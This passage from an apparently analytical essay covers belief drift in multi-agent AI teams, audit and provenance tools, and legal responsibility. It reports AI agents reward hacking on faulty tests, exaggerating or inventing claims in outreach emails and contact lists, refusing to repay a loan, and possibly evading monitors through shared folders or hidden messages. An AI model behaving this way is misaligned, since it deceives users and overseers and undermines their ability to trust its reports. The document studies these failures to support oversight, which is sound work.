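In *Mind Viruses*, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions gave almost total protection. Warnings helped less in other studies. In Becker and colleagues' tests, a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when agents voted. Yu and colleagues' reminder lowered acceptance by less than five points. Their reminder was more general than the warning in *Mind Viruses*, which may explain part of the gap. But the models and tasks also differed, and Yu and colleagues' agents were shown false articles that looked like evidence.

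Papadopoulos and colleagues also passed ideas down chains of up to ten agents, each of which kept only its files between conversations, and the ideas often changed along the way. A message about the rights of AI systems lost the part about rights and became a vague promise to take other minds seriously. Another, about American dominance, shrank to a remark about the kind of computer the agents were running on. In some chains the message kept spreading just as well after its original content had faded. Neither the averaging model nor Xie and colleagues' model can represent this kind of drift, in which the claim itself changes as agents retell it.

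### When a norm changes instead of a belief

A team can also change what it considers acceptable without changing its view of the facts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

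The norm changed, meaning the conduct that these agents treated as permitted, and this didn't require a false belief. They had the rule in their instructions, and the record correctly showed that the cheat had been accepted. Acceptance can't fully explain the cheating, though. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated, perhaps because the example showed them how. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

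The new norm weakened when it was passed on only through written notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12 and a second to 2, although a warning had much less effect once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

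The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a similar case in a larger group at Google DeepMind. Cheating spread suddenly among 100 agents working on math problems, and other agents tried to counter it but had no tools to stop it.

Correcting facts in a memory store would not fix this kind of change. If the firm's agents learn from each other that nobody minds an unchecked figure, they could keep adding unchecked figures even if every figure now in the store is right.

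### Three cases from the AI Village

The AI Village has produced cases that no researcher planted. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes one in which several Claude models emailed charities to promote an online tool that agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. Only Heifer International replied, and it turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".

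The claim became more exaggerated over dozens of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections and understood it, but later described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Opus 4.1's memory file still contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim.

This closely fits the definition of drift, since the only first-hand evidence was two rejections. It is less clear that the agents' beliefs drifted, because these were promotional emails and the agents may have been exaggerating to persuade. Their claims changed a great deal without any change in what they had stored. Retelling can't be the whole cause, because in another campaign, for a word game, most of the agents began inventing users and endorsements after five to ten emails, even though no colleague had started a misleading claim.

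Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes a second case, which began inside one agent. OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent came to believe that the list existed, and the team lost more than eight hours to it. o3 tended to invent placeholder data and later treat it as real. The Village's staff suspected that summarizing o3's memory removed the reminder that the data was fake. If so, the claim had drifted from placeholder to fact before any other agent heard it. Tekofsky adds that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, had not shown this failure.

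The third case, from August 2026, is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 owed a loan on Manifold Markets, a prediction site, and at first meant to repay it. Then someone broke into its account. GLM-5.2, an agent looking after the others' well-being, described users' requests for repayment as a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign". Soon afterwards Opus 4.6 broadened a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure over the loan. The next day it refused to repay even if someone gave it the full amount. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.5 found an earlier message in which it had passed on a repayment request. The message no longer fitted the team's story, and Opus 4.5 suspected that it had itself been hacked.

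In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, an outside observer, floomf2653, reconstructed these events from the Village's recordings and argues that GLM-5.2's description led to the refusal. The recordings support the order of events but can't prove that the description caused the refusal. The break-in was real evidence that called for some caution, so part of the change was justified. Opus 4.6 also explained that paying would contradict its goal. Updating, drift and the pursuit of a goal were mixed together, as they probably will be in most real cases.

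Agents sometimes stop an error before it spreads. In *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of a confusing day in the Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that it couldn't find a comment an Opus agent claimed to have answered. The Opus agent accepted that it might have imagined the comment and set out to check. But Kozobarich found that although the agents write detailed guides and lessons and can search the Village's history, they rarely go back to these records.

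### Planted and spontaneous errors

Most of the experimental evidence on false beliefs in teams comes from errors that researchers planted. Xie and colleagues planted an error even when studying errors that arise inside a team. Researchers do this because they know when a planted claim started, that it is false and what to search for.

Planted errors may spread differently from an agent's own mistakes. Many were defended by an agent that never gave up, or appeared in polished articles that nothing contradicted, so the experiments could exaggerate the danger. The experiments could also understate it, because a planted claim often conflicts with what the models learned in training, which gives the agents a reason to doubt it. A mistake that comes from the models' shared training would seem right to every copy on the team.

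*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) comes closer to measuring spontaneous error. Six agents discussed 1,317 questions from two public test sets for five rounds each, and Jamshidi counted claims that were both unsupported and wrong. Discussion amplified such claims by a factor of 1.34, or 1.08 with a defense that checked claims and gave unreliable agents less influence. Each false claim led on average to 1.08 more without the defense, just enough to keep spreading, and to 0.81 more with it, so false claims tended to die out. However, the questions in one test set were chosen to invite common misconceptions, and we can infer little from five rounds on a single question about notes that agents summarize and reuse for weeks.

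Vaid's first round also had no planted example, yet 33 percent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. A change that seems spontaneous can therefore start with whoever wrote the instructions.

The Village's cases arose on their own, but they can't show how common such drift is. Tekofsky describes them only as proof that certain behavior can happen. The Village has one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so there is no second run to compare. Observers also tend to write about the most striking episodes. None of these studies measures how often an ordinary team turns "may renew" into "will renew" when it works for weeks from documents that nobody has tampered with.

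## What human overseers can find out about a team's beliefs

Suppose the firm buys the company and then learns that the largest customer never promised to renew. A director asks when the agents became sure of the renewal, and why. The answer may be in the agents' contexts, messages and notes. Whether the director can find it depends on what the software recorded and whether anyone can read that much material.

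### Six questions about a claim

An auditor, meaning anyone who checks the team's work from outside, can ask six questions about a claim:

1. What is stored, and where?
2. Who wrote it?
3. On what evidence?
4. Who read it?
5. What did it change?
6. Can the team withdraw it, along with everything derived from it?

The table uses the $41m figure that worker 2 found in the loan file as its example. Under private memory, worker 2 leaves the figure out of its report. Under shared memory, it saves the figure in a store that every agent searches.

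| Question | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| What is stored? | $41m, in worker 2's context or a saved transcript | A note giving $41m, which one search can find |
| Who wrote it? | Worker 2, the only agent with access | Whoever the version history names |
| On what evidence? | The transcript shows the page worker 2 read | Unclear, unless the note cites the loan file |
| Who read it? | Only worker 2 | Every agent whose search returned the note |
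| What did it change? | Nothing outside worker 2's own work | Unknown until someone reruns the work without it |
| Can the team withdraw it? | Yes, by correcting one context | Only if the store records which notes build on it |

Claims are harder to find in private memory than in shared memory, but easier to contain. An auditor who doesn't know about the $41m figure would have to open every worker's transcript to find it. The researchers who traced conflicting figures through a data room could do so because they had planted the figures themselves.

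A complete log would record each document an agent opened, each message, and each note it wrote or read. The auditor could use it to establish what the team had stored and asserted, but not what it had acted on. For example, the log would show that the lead had $48m in its context when it wrote the advice, and that it did not have $41m. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the lead relied on the figure, because it might have recommended the purchase for the company's patents and mentioned revenue in passing.

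To find out whether the difference in revenue figures affected the lead's recommendation, someone has to rerun the lead's final step several times with each figure. If the lead recommends the purchase in nine out of ten runs with the higher figure and two out of ten with the lower one, the difference mattered. If the counts are nine and eight, it probably had little effect on the recommendation, though it could still have affected the price.

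The lead's explanation can't replace this test. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, points out that a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions. Habits from training, such as trusting annual reports over loan files, don't appear in a log. A log also can't determine which figure counts as the team's belief when the agents hold different ones, because that depends on which account of group belief the auditor adopts.

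### Tracing advice back to its sources

A provenance graph shows how the items and events recorded in a log are linked. Items include documents, notes and answers, and events include opening a file or calling a model. An auditor can follow the links back from a piece of advice to the annual report it was based on, or forward from a wrong note to everything that used it.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system of this kind. The system extends W3C PROV, a web standard that links data to the activities that produced it and to the people or programs responsible. A developer adds one line of code to each tool an agent can use. Whenever the tool runs, the software records its inputs and outputs and which agent ran it. A second piece of code sits between the agent and the language model and saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings.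 The software then joins these records into one graph.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated how a user can trace an agent's decisions in a workflow modeled on metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several control settings, and an agent chooses one of the settings. The choice feeds into the next layer, so one bad decision can affect the rest of the part. If the choice for layer 2 looks odd, a user can retrieve the prompt and response behind it, trace the inputs back to the sensor data, and list the later layers that the choice influenced.

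In a preliminary demonstration, Souza and colleagues showed that the graph could answer five example queries, but they did not measure how often it led someone to the true cause of an error. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

Some links in such a graph are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues sort the links into nine relations in four families, according to what it takes to establish them.

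| Family | Relations | In the company case | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Use, generate, update | The lead used worker 1's report | Software records most of these |
| Content | Derive | A remark about borrowing limits restates a revenue note | Compare the two texts |
| Cause | Trigger, depend on | The price depended on the $48m | Usually, change the figure and rerun |
| Evidence | Support, contradict, invalidate | The loan file contradicts the $48m | Read both and judge |

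A false note can cause a decision without supporting it, so it is important to distinguish what caused a decision from the evidence for it. For example, a misread revenue figure could lead the firm to offer too little, even though nothing in the loan file justified the offer.

Wang and colleagues also ask how each link came to exist. The software may have recorded it as it happened, a person or model may have inferred it later, or the agent may have declared it. They consider declared links the weakest, because an agent may cite a source that does not support its claim. If an auditor's graph draws all three kinds as identical lines, the auditor cannot tell a guess from a recorded link.

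There is also no accepted way yet to check how complete or accurate these graphs are, although a firm can buy or build software that draws them. Annotators can disagree about whether an answer depended on a page that the agent read but didn't need, so one run can have several defensible graphs. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests the whole chain from evidence through memory to the final action and its repair.

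### Withdrawing a claim and what depends on it

A graph can show which notes rest on a mistake, but someone still has to remove them. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that removes them automatically. Like a database, it distinguishes between writing a note and committing it.

Take the case in which worker 2 misreads $41m as $14m. Its note enters MemTX as a draft, which other agents normally can't see. The note has a source, a confidence level, a period for which it is valid, a list of who may read it, and links to any earlier notes it came from. Before other agents can use it, it has to pass four checks:

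- The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is one the system trusts highly.
- The note is valid at the current time.
- It doesn't lose to a competing note. A draft fails if another agent has committed a rival figure since the draft's transaction began. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a conflict between two equally authoritative sources goes to a person.
- It doesn't rest on a note that the system is about to withdraw.

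A gate also holds back actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, while relevant drafts are still waiting for a decision.

The $14m note could pass all four checks, since worker 2 was confident, the loan file is a respectable source and no other note contradicted it. MemTX helps once someone spots the misreading and withdraws the note. It follows the links and also withdraws worker 3's conclusion about the borrowing limit. It sets aside any summary that used the figure, so the team can rebuild it from what remains. If the lead has already emailed its advice, MemTX records the email as an effect it can't reverse.

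Li and colleagues had a program check 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system. None broke the rules on blocking actions and withdrawing dependent notes. This is strong evidence that the code does what its designers intended, but it has no bearing on whether the beliefs in the store are true.

They also tested MemTX with five language models on 90 cases they had written, 60 with a trap and 30 without. MemTX had the highest success rate of nine methods with four of the models. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it effectively tied with the best other method, succeeding in 75.6 percent of cases compared with 77.8 percent. In a further 24 episodes about customer refunds, MemTX never led to an irreversible action based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, the method it had tied with led to such actions in a quarter of the episodes.

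The comparison favors MemTX by design. Li and colleagues wrote a harder set of 56 cases and built each group of them around one part of their system, so a method without that part was bound to do badly on that group. They explain that no existing dataset contained the failures they wanted to study. That is a fair reason for writing new cases, but the results don't show how MemTX would do on failures that someone else chose.

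Even in its strictest form, the gate only requires the store to hold at least one fully approved belief before an irreversible action. That belief need not relate to the action, so an approved note of the company's address would be enough. The main tests with language models used a looser form that doesn't require any fully approved belief.

### A separate layer for beliefs

In *Auditable Belief Updates*, Li and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, an explicit belief layer. Before replying to a message, a language model translates it into proposed changes to the stored belief records, such as raising the strength of one belief or linking two others. A program called a cognitive firewall then compares the size of each change with the evidence for it, and blocks large changes that have little evidence and seem to exploit an easily manipulated belief. An auditor could look up what changed,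 when, and on what grounds.

Under the proposal, the software would also check agreement between agents before letting the team's shared opinion influence an agent's belief. It would check whether the sources are independent, how good the evidence is, whether the agents seem to be coordinating, and whether the agreement extends beyond one cluster of agents. Three notes that all repeat worker 2's misreading would fail the independence check and should count for little. The proposal doesn't specify how to measure independence, the same problem that caused several admission rules for shared memory to fail.

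Li and colleagues built a prototype of the firewall, but the part that judges group agreement remains a proposal. They tried the prototype on 1,013 cases of deception involving images. A judge model rated 67.9 percent of direct responses unsafe, compared with 8.2 percent after the firewall, which wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless cases. On 400 attacks through tools and memory, the firewall reduced the share in which the agent chose the attacker's tool from 6.5 percent to zero. These tests of whether the firewall stops attacks don't show that an auditor who read the belief records would learn what guided the agent.

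Li and colleagues discuss several objections, including that the layer adds complexity without a clear benefit, because agents already do well on tests of strategic reasoning without it. The layer may even cause errors in short, harmless tasks, since each translation between messages and records can go wrong. Safeguards that look for manipulation may also block legitimate messages, much as filters for harmful speech misclassify some dialects. Li and colleagues propose using the layer where uncertainty and accountability matter most, and limiting changes backed by weak evidence instead of trying to guess anyone's intentions.

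They also see ways to abuse a system that records which beliefs are easy to shift. It could invade a user's privacy or help a platform steer what users treat as credible. If only a few companies had such systems, those companies would gain influence over what people believe. When a change in belief contributes to harm, it would still be hard to separate the system's part from that of its surroundings.

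A language model writes the records, and nothing guarantees that they match what drives the agent's decisions. The records could list revenue as uncertain while the lead agent prices the company as if the $48m figure were certain. They can help an auditor ask better questions, but finding out what a belief changed still requires a rerun.

### Naming the agent and the step that went wrong

After a failure, an auditor may want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. Researchers call identifying them failure attribution, and have tested whether language models can do it from a log. The 2025 benchmark Who&When has 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

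*DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple method in which a model goes through the log step by step. In three sets of results, the model identified the right agent in 41 to 47 percent of runs and the exact step in 22 to 27 percent. About 60 percent of its answers were within three steps of the right one. Answers that close can help an engineer find a fault, but they are a poor basis for blaming a particular agent. *AgenTracer*, presented at a 2026 conference, found lower accuracy for general reasoning models, usually below 10 percent, and did better with a small model trained for the job.

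It may help to check how agents used their information as well as where they got it. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A graph would link the answer to the program's output, which was correct, so the link alone would not reveal the misreading.

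Guo and colleagues' method first estimates which earlier steps each step depends on. It then checks up to two of these links per step to see whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Finally, it reads the whole log and these findings and picks the decisive step. On 1,228 failed runs, it identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the log. Without the checks, the links had mixed effects. Adding the checks improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups of runs where Guo and colleagues tested this.

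The company case would be hard for such a method, because the error was an omission. Worker 2 read the $41m figure and didn't pass it on, so no link runs from it to the advice. An auditor who follows the advice back to its sources will reach the annual report and find that every agent on the way copied it correctly.

Newer benchmarks are larger because researchers plant errors instead of waiting for them to occur. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting a failure. This makes the right answer certain, but it can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in one group of runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 cases. In those cases, picking the last step with recorded reasoning would find the error without any need to read the reasoning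 itself.

GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did not use this shortcut, and found the faulty step in 56 to 59 percent of these runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored nearly 100 percent. When Xu and Gao added reasoning text after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. A high score on planted errors may therefore come from a shortcut that would fail on real ones. This makes it hard to interpret the remark in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) that attribution is nearly solved for the single-agent runs in the same benchmark.

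Results on errors that agents made on their own matter more to the firm than results on planted errors. In another benchmark, Xu and Gao examined 55 such failures separately. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each identified the first faulty turn in 54.5 percent of them. A simple program that used only the words of a single turn did so in 20 percent, although it had beaten GPT-4.1 on the planted errors.

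Several agents in a team can be at fault at once. When Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on 600 conversations with planted faults, it named exactly the right set of faulty agents 20.7 percent of the time. On a score that gives partial credit, it did no better than blaming every agent in every conversation. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

People don't always agree either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the question can have more than one reasonable answer. In the company case, better advice could have followed if worker 2 had reported the $41m, if the lead had opened the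 loan file, or if one worker had read both documents. Choosing the earliest would place the fault in how the lead divided the reading. That rule gives a benchmark one answer per run, but it doesn't settle who was most at fault.

### What the log leaves out

Every tool so far depends on links between claims and their sources, and agents often fail to supply them. In one group of MemTX's harder tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX can block such a summary if the agent declares where the content came from. The agents didn't declare it, and every method failed every case with every model. Other agents also repeated entries from a shared store without naming them. Missing links are the most serious weakness of withdrawal by link. If worker 3 restates the $14m in its own words and cites nothing, its note will remain after the original is withdrawn.

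Software can close part of this gap by recording what each agent had in its context when it wrote a note. That record covers everything the agent might have used, which is far more than it did use, so if the firm withdrew every note written by an agent that had once seen the $14m, it could lose most of the store.

A log can also credit a decision to the wrong person. Suppose the lead sends the finance director a draft and the director replies, "Thanks, will read tonight." The lead then writes in the store that the director has approved a price based on $48m. The log accurately shows that the lead wrote this note at a certain time, but an auditor who relies on the note will believe that a person approved the price when no person did. The same can happen if an agent works through the director's account, because the software then lists the director as the author. Failure attribution tools inherit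 such mistakes. BLADE, for example, picks a step and names the actor the log lists for it. It is safer to keep the director's own message and link the decision to that.

Agents may also communicate through channels that overseers don't monitor. Suppose the firm blocks messages between its three workers so that each reaches its own conclusions, but they share a folder for temporary files. Worker 1 leaves its revenue figure there, and the others copy it. The message log is empty, so an overseer who trusts the design will treat the three matching figures as independent. If the software also logged every file the agents opened, an auditor could reconstruct the exchange afterwards, but only if they thought to check that folder. The log would still not show why the workers used the folder.

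Agents can exchange messages as vectors, the long lists of numbers that a language model turns its context into before it produces any text. Software with access to the internals of two models can pass these vectors directly from one to the other. Even if a log stored every number, an auditor couldn't read them as a claim about, say, revenue. The auditor could ask the receiving model what the vectors meant, but its answer would be another agent's statement to verify. Rerunning the model without the vectors would show whether they changed its decision, but not what they meant.

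In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents' communication may drift beyond what people can understand, and that agents may avoid monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary-looking content. They present these as concerns to plan for and don't measure how often they happen. For now, a firm that needs to audit its agents can require them to send all messages in plain text instead of vectors, though plain text can still carry hidden meanings.

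### Volume, privacy and summaries

A full audit quickly becomes too big to do by hand. A run of 120 steps has 7,140 pairs in which the later step might have used the earlier one. BLADE's limit of two sources per step cuts this to fewer than 240. In its tests, selective checking covered only 13 to 23 percent as many pairs as a full check, and did as well or better on three groups of runs. Reruns take more work, since each possible cause needs at least one. They are practical for the few figures that set the price, but not for every sentence in the store.

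Logs also copy the material they describe. If worker 2 reads the loan file, a full record of its context contains that file, and the bank may not have allowed the firm to keep a copy or show it to an outside auditor. Deleting sensitive parts protects the bank but can remove the page that the auditor needs. Short retention periods, such as Claude Code's default of 30 days, can also delete that page before anyone knows to look for it, because a firm may take months to discover that a company's revenue was lower than it thought.

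The party that holds the log may have something to hide. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no evidence that the systems protect their records from later changes. Such protection matters little to an engineer fixing the firm's own agents, but a great deal to a buyer, insurer or court that has to trust someone else's record. One possible remedy is to sign only the log's structure, meaning its entries, links and order, without the contents. An outsider could then detect a deleted or moved entry without reading the loan file, although the signed log could still contain mistaken links.

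Few people can read a whole log, so reviewers will often ask for a summary, most obviously from the team itself. That summary will tend to repeat the failures the reviewer is looking for. A lead agent that never saw the $41m can't mention it, and one whose notes list the renewal as "likely" will report it as likely, even though worker 2 originally wrote "may". A model outside the team can write the summary from the original logs, but if it is a copy of the model the team uses, it may leave out the same details as unimportant.

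Reviewers can detect drift in a store by checking a small random sample of its claims against the original documents. Suppose 5 percent of the claims in a large store have become firmer than their sources. A reviewer who checks 20 claims at random has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of these, and one who checks 60 has a 95 percent chance. Random checks are unlikely to find one particular error, however, since a sample of 20 claims out of 400 would include the renewal only one time in twenty. The firm should therefore always check the claims that the price depends on, and use random checks for the rest.

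## Who is answerable for what the team believes

An audit of the company case could show that worker 2 read the $41m figure in the loan file and left it out of its report. That would explain how the advice went wrong, but it would not settle who has to answer for it or who should pay.

### Cause, blame, answerability and liability

Suppose a reporter mishears a source, and a newspaper wrongly prints that a restaurant failed a health inspection. The reporter caused the error. Whether the reporter deserves blame depends on how much care was reasonable, and a bad phone line might be an excuse. The editor is answerable for the story, even if he or she was on vacation when it ran, and has to find out how the error got into print, explain it and publish a correction. The publisher is liable if a court can make it pay the restaurant.

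Answerability is an ongoing duty to explain a belief or decision, correct it and bear its consequences. The consequences need not be legal, since an editor can lose their job without owing the restaurant anything. In the company case, worker 2's short report helped cause the bad advice, but that doesn't mean anyone deserves blame. A manager who signed the advice could be answerable for it, and the firm could be liable to a lender that relied on it.

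### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally the operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use. Matthias argues that it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a machine did if nobody had enough control over it.

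Applied to the revenue figure, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can justly answer for a belief only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over how the belief arose.
2. No person knew or controlled what the team came to hold about revenue.
3. The agents can't answer for it.
4. So nobody answers for it.

Matthias also draws a contrast that makes the gap look smaller for agent teams than for elevators. Older AI systems stored facts as explicit symbols that people could inspect and correct, whereas people can only infer from a neural network's behavior what it has learned. An agent team has both kinds of knowledge. Anyone with access to the store can read a note that gives the wrong revenue and correct it, even though nobody can look up in the weights why copies of a model trust annual reports.

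### What a designer should have expected

Nobody at the firm knew that worker 2 would leave out the $41m, but designers can be negligent without foreseeing the particular error if they should have foreseen that kind of error and could reasonably have prevented it. In Zhang and colleagues' data-room experiment, when workers had between them read two conflicting figures, they usually left at least one out of their reports. A developer who knows this and still keeps the lead from opening the documents controls the risk of an omission, even without controlling which figure is omitted.

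In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) likewise denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings.

Negligence doesn't cover every case, because even in a well-designed team a model can misread a page. It is also hard to say what reasonable care requires when most experiments on agent teams are less than two years old.

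### Duties that come with a role

Someone who accepts a role, as the editor did, must sometimes answer for things they neither knew about nor controlled. List argues that people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they knowingly operate it, authorize its use, or design it. A manager who let the team of agents advise on the purchase authorized its use, even without reading the loan file.

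*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI by declaring that they do. A declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain and correct, as when a new manager takes over a project along with its past mistakes. But it can't make the manager guilty of someone else's carelessness, or of carelessness that never happened.

The person in such a role can also become a scapegoat. List quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that it would be unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for autonomous weapons the officer could not control. A firm that appoints someone to answer for its agents should therefore give that person access to the transcripts, time to read them and the power to stop the work.

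### Payment without fault

Under strict liability, an owner or operator pays for harm even if nobody was at fault. List suggests this approach, modeled on the food industry, for AI systems that can't be responsible agents themselves. List expects it to encourage safer systems and insurance. Nobody would have to prove what the developer knew or which agent made the decisive mistake.

Strict liability provides compensation, but not an explanation or a correction. An insurer could pay for the loss while the wrong figure stays in the store. The rule also doesn't help when the operator harms itself. If the firm runs the agents and overpays for the company on their advice, it already bears the loss.

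### Treating the team as responsible

List also questions whether only human beings can answer for anything. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility. He had already argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that organizations themselves can be responsible, and used this view to support making companies liable in civil and even criminal law.

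List argues that an AI system could also be responsible if it could make moral judgments and act on them, had reasonable access to the information it needed, and controlled its own choices. The team in the company case doesn't meet the information condition, because the lead could see only the workers' reports. A developer could fix that by giving the lead access to the documents.

It is harder to tell whether a team can make moral judgments. List wrote in 2021 that existing systems did not yet meet his conditions. Current models can discuss whether a choice was right and give reasons for it, but those reasons may not have produced the choice. Even a team that met every condition would have no money to pay compensation, and its agents' contexts might be gone by the time anyone complained.

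List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or people who legally represent them, are fit to be held responsible. That responsibility might have to be backed by assets or insurance. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check quality. He adds that transferring liability to people or companies works only by applying existing rules about group responsibility. If so, the firm can answer for its agents' work much as it answers for its accounting department.

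### Who can inspect, correct and compensate

Holding a person or company answerable is of little use if they can't find out what happened, fix it or make up for it.

| Candidate | Inspect | Correct | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model and agent software | The design, but often not the customer's files | Training and default settings, for every customer | Often able to, though its contracts may limit what it owes |
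| Deploying organization | Transcripts, store and original documents, if it kept them | How the team divides work, what the store contains, the advice | From its assets or insurance |
| User who relies on the advice | The advice, and any records the organization opens to them | Can question or reject the advice | Rarely, for a loss this large |
| Keeper of the shared store | Entries, earlier versions and perhaps a list of readers | Entries, but not copies already in agents' contexts | A vendor might, an employee could not |
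| The team itself | Its own contexts and notes, while they last | Its notes, once it learns of the error | Nothing to pay with |

The deploying organization should be answerable by default, because it chose to rely on the agents and can do something useful under every heading. But it can't retrain a model that gives too much weight to annual reports, so the developer should answer for faults that appear in every customer's team. If the organization has to pay someone because of such a fault, its contract with the developer may let it recover the money.

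Whoever maintains the memory store is responsible only for keeping an accurate history and telling readers when an entry changes. A user who had a loan file and ignored it is more answerable than one who never had access to it.

### Adding up what employees know

Some laws punish a company only if it knew certain facts. When each employee knew only some of those facts, courts have to decide whether the company knew them all.

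The best-known case for adding together what each employee knows is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The jury convicted the bank and acquitted two former head tellers.

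The First Circuit upheld the conviction and called the instruction proper and necessary. The court reasoned that large companies divide up their work and knowledge, and should not escape liability just because no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine.

Adding up what employees knew was not enough to convict the bank, because the crime had to be willful. The jury had to find either that an employee willfully failed to report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Evidence also suggested that individual employees knew the whole rule. A former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to report them because the man was "a good customer". The case is therefore a weak test of whether scattered knowledge alone can make a company guilty.

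### The case against adding it up

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the doctrine for fraud claims in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). The company (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material and had promised to avoid conflicts of interest. It also worked for businesses with a stake in such recycling. The trial judge told the jury it could combine everything that SAIC's employees and agents knew. The trial award, including tripled damages and penalties, came to about $6.5m.

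The D.C. Circuit threw out the fraud verdict. The law on false claims requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. Pooling employees' knowledge could make a company guilty of fraud for failing to communicate, even if every employee was honest and the company took reasonable steps to find conflicts. In an earlier case against Philip Morris, the tobacco company in Lackey's example of a group that lies, the same court had doubted that comparing a company's public statements with its employees' combined knowledge could prove intent to defraud.

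The D.C. Circuit distinguished the bank's case partly by saying that proof of intent there had depended on particular employees. That is debatable, since the jury could also have relied on the indifference of the bank as a whole.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the doctrine, but it said that if a company's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, this may help to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. The court also upheld the verdict that SAIC had broken its contract. In a 2013 ruling with the same title, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to decide the fraud claims without a trial, because the parties still disputed what SAIC knew.

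### Whose knowledge counts when software acts

Both American cases were about what people knew, but the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with contracts that software made while no person was watching. B2C2 used its own program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders keeping its market active. The exchange then automatically closed other customers' positions at B2C2's fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

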